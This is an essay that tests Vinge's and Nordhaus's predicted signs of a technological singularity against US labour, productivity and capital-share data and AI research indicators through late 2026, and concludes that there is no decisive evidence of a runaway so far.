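Unemployment is the easiest sign to check. In 1993 Vinge expected machines to take over "higher and higher level jobs", leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite and finally bringing true technological unemployment. He added in 1998 that the unemployment would have to persist, and that a shift of jobs to new sectors would not count.

It had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), American employers had 7.52 million vacancies in September, 333,000 more than in August. Layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. The number of people who quit their jobs rose to 3.4 million, which suggests that most of them did not expect to have trouble finding another.

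An August 2026 update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, and the gap had widened. This may be an early form of Vinge's symptom, because beginners often do the routine work that AI can most easily take over. It doesn't meet his definition, though, because a young person who can't get a programming job may find work in another field.

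Vinge's second symptom was an end to crippling shortages of skilled people at the most effective research organisations. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so good researchers were evidently still scarce then. Machines have since taken over more of the work, but people still direct it. This symptom could appear without a runaway, because a laboratory with all the researchers it wanted could still be short of computers.

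Vinge's third symptom, the switch to biological methods of building software, has clearly appeared with neural networks. He expected people to trust such software with their lives if a system was too large and complex for ordinary engineering, because they had already relied on unpredictable animals in emergencies. He gave Lassie as an example. Driverless taxis now use neural networks to recognise pedestrians.

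But this symptom is mainly evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, and much weaker evidence that progress will accelerate once the software works. Dog breeding is also a biological method, and thousands of years of it have not produced dogs that can breed better dogs themselves.

The remaining symptoms are harder to judge. Vinge expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster, and guessed that the time this took had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. He also expected other artists to share the science fiction writers' problem, and had heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once technology could produce anything visible.

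Vinge's own idea has become more respectable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a July 2026 statement in which a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. But this was 33 years after Vinge's essay, and the idea was supposed to spread in eighteen months. The statement is also a forecast, so it doesn't show that the transformation has begun.

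### Nordhaus's tests

For Nordhaus, a singularity has arrived when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, machines replace labour easily and keep improving, which should change several economic statistics long before growth gets that high. He checked whether American data showed those changes.

The number of tests depends on the version of Nordhaus's paper. The 2015 version had seven, one about what consumers buy and six about production. Futurism counted two of the seven as met. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, listed the six production tests, which included the price of capital goods and the growth of wages. By the January 2017 draft, Nordhaus had replaced the capital price and wage tests with tests of the elasticity of substitution and of productivity that official statistics miss. The Stanford Digital Economy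 Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six production tests for the 2021 journal version.

The consumer test is whether people spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall quickly, such as electronics. Nordhaus found a slight tendency in the opposite direction across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on telecommunications, internet services and similar products did rise, but in his model consumers alone cannot cause unlimited acceleration.

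The elasticity test gave ambiguous results for capital as a whole but more promising ones for information capital, which appeared to replace other inputs fairly easily. However, the elasticity for equipment may have been below 1 since 2000.

If a singularity is approaching, productivity should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus found that productivity growth in the United States had peaked in the 1950s and been slow since 1970. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary release *Productivity and Costs* (5 November 2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

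Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker. To separate out this effect, economists calculate total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital don't account for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reported a gain of 0.8% in 2025, when output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7% (figures are rounded). The gain in 2024 was 1.5%. Indeed Hiring Lab concluded that capital spending, including spending on AI, contributed more to the rise in output per hour in 2025 than in 2024, and greater efficiency contributed less. So far, total factor productivity is evidence against a singularity.

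In Nordhaus's model, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and growth passes 20% a year at about the time the share reaches 80%. He found that the share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years.

The trend has continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47% grows by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% around 2096, so the record low has hardly changed Nordhaus's date. He also warned that nobody fully understood the rise. The remainder includes the income of self-employed people, for example, and some economists thought that much of the rise came from housing or measurement errors.

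**Capital relative to output.** Nordhaus expected the stock of capital to grow ever faster than output if a singularity were approaching, but found that the ratio of capital to output had been falling slowly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, output per unit of capital fell by 0.1% in 2025 after rising by 0.3% in 2024, so the ratio has barely changed.

The economists at Stanford dropped this test because they weren't sure which way the ratio should go. In a highly automated economy each machine might produce more and more, so a given output would need less capital. In Nordhaus's model, the direction depends on how capital is measured. He uses "efficiency units", so a machine twice as good counts as two machines. Measured that way, capital grows faster than output until machines earn nearly all income. But the number of machines needed for each unit of output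 eventually falls by 10% a year, because the machines keep getting better. The test therefore works only if statisticians measure improvements in quality accurately, which is especially difficult for AI.

If a singularity were approaching, computers, software and similar assets should come to dominate the capital stock. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, a *Financial Times* column about the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper, put their share at only 6 or 7%. Nordhaus found that the share was rising, but so slowly that it would take more than a century to become dominant.

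Spending has since grown sharply. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a paper that puts investment by the five largest data centre companies at about $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. In the paper's model, average economic growth rises from 2% to 7%, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far below Nordhaus's 20%. Heavy investment reflects what companies expect, though, and they can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time.

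Defenders of the singularity sometimes argue that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus accepted that the statistics underestimated the gains from mobile phones. But if computers and software were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the companies that use them would appear to become more productive for no visible reason. A bakery with much better software, for example, would produce more bread from what looked like the same ingredients, workers and equipment. Nordhaus found no broad improvement of this kind up to 2014.

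| Test | Versions | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods with fast-falling prices | 2015, 2017 | Takes a growing share | Slightly shrinking share | No official series |
| Elasticity between labour and capital | 2017, 2021 | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | No regularly updated estimate |
| Productivity growth | All | Rises | Slow since 1970 | 2.2% a year since 2019, equal to the average since 1947 |
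| Capital's share of income | All | Approaches 100% | Rising; 80% around 2100 | About 47%, a record |
| Capital relative to output | All | Rises ever faster | Falling slowly | Almost unchanged |
| Information capital's share of all capital | All | Approaches 100% | Rising; over a century away | Still rising |
| Unmeasured productivity | 2017, 2021 | Grows | No sign up to 2014 | No regularly updated estimate |
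| Price of capital goods relative to wages | 2015 | Falls ever faster | No acceleration | Dropped |
| Wage growth | 2015 | Speeds up | Slowing | Hourly pay after inflation up 1.0% in a year |

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford economists kept three of Nordhaus's six tests and added others, for a total of twelve indicators. For each one they fitted a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, then simulated what would have happened if the trend had become flat after 2010. A reading higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation. One higher than 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence, and one in the lowest fifth counts as contradictory.

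On 1 July 2026 two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. If nothing had changed since 2010, one would expect an average of about 0.6 strong readings, 1.8 mild ones and 2.4 contradictory ones. The actual readings are clearly better evidence of a transformation, but three of the six positive indicators are closely related, since they measure the shares of computers, software and research in the capital stock. The economists concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

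The two indicators labeled strong are also weaker evidence than that label suggests. They are capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. Both were already rising before 2019 and have continued to rise. Because the comparison assumes a flat trend after 2010, an old trend can count as strong evidence even if AI has had no effect on it.

One of the new indicators would detect something closer to a runaway. It measures the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose that when a $100 chip is sold, $40 goes to the chipmaker's investors, $20 to its workers and $40 to a supplier of materials, and half of the supplier's $40 goes to its own investors. The share for capital is then 60%. At 100%, machines would be making the product, and the machines that make it, without any paid human labour. For electronics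 the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign that factories are close to reproducing themselves without people.

### Could the tests give early warning?

Nordhaus thought the displacement of workers would "flash warning signals" and leave people time to decide how to live with it. This happens in his simulation, where capital's share climbs for decades before growth passes 20%. But the length of the warning depends heavily on how fast machines improve.

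With the two-input formula and an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows as the fifth root of machine input per worker. For that ratio to rise from 47:53 to 80:20, about a 4.5-fold increase, machine input per worker has to grow about 1,900-fold. This takes 79 years if machine input per worker grows 10% a year, and less than 19 if it grows 50% a year. Extending a past trend in a straight line, as Nordhaus did, would give roughly the right date in the slow case but a date about half a century too late in the fast one.

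Official figures also arrive late and change afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. It publishes total factor productivity only once a year. The delays hardly matter if the transformation takes decades, but a takeoff of a few months could be over before it showed up in the annual data, and economic statistics would be useless in Vinge's hundred-hour version.

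Interest rates might give an earlier signal, because they depend partly on what people expect. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher returns. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded interest rates neutral in its June tracker and mild in July. But lenders may fail to see a singularity coming, and rates can rise for many other reasons, including government borrowing.

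Vinge expected signs of the Singularity to accumulate, but he expected its trigger to be a surprise. In his 1993 essay he imagined researchers protesting afterwards that they "were just tweaking some parameters". On that view, people could see rising unemployment as a sign of danger but couldn't use it to predict the date.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

An intelligence explosion would begin in AI research, so signs of one should appear there before they reach the economy. Unfortunately, the companies doing the research also produce most of the measurements.

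In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. It separately found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings are compatible. If the work that Claude leads had taken people 26% of the total time, and Claude now did it instantly, research would be only about 35% faster. Doubling the speed this way would require Claude to do half the work instantly. The index is therefore good evidence that automation is spreading quickly inside one company, but it doesn't measure the speed of research.

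OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

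Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a more independent check, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Since April 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. The rise from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is close to that rate. The index therefore shows one acceleration, which came well before machines led much of the research, and no clear second one.

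In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models had improved greatly on other tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

Naam and Amodei could both be right. By Yudkowsky's chain-reaction test, a feedback loop dies out if each improvement triggers less than one other of similar size. For example, if every gain brings another 30% as large, an initial gain of 10% grows to only about 14%. Naam's evidence counts against a strong loop, but Amodei's claim requires only a weak one, which ordinary variation in the results could easily hide.

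A faster rise in Epoch's index wouldn't settle the matter either, because companies keep buying more computers, which could speed up progress without any help from machine researchers. Cunningham and his colleagues' "growth spurts" would also look like the start of an explosion until the machines ran out of things they could improve. The most useful evidence would come from a company that kept its computers and human staff roughly constant and still found that each improvement took less time than the last.

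Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, tentatively extrapolate that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happens and the index is still rising by 14 or 15 points a year, Naam's argument will be much stronger than it is now.
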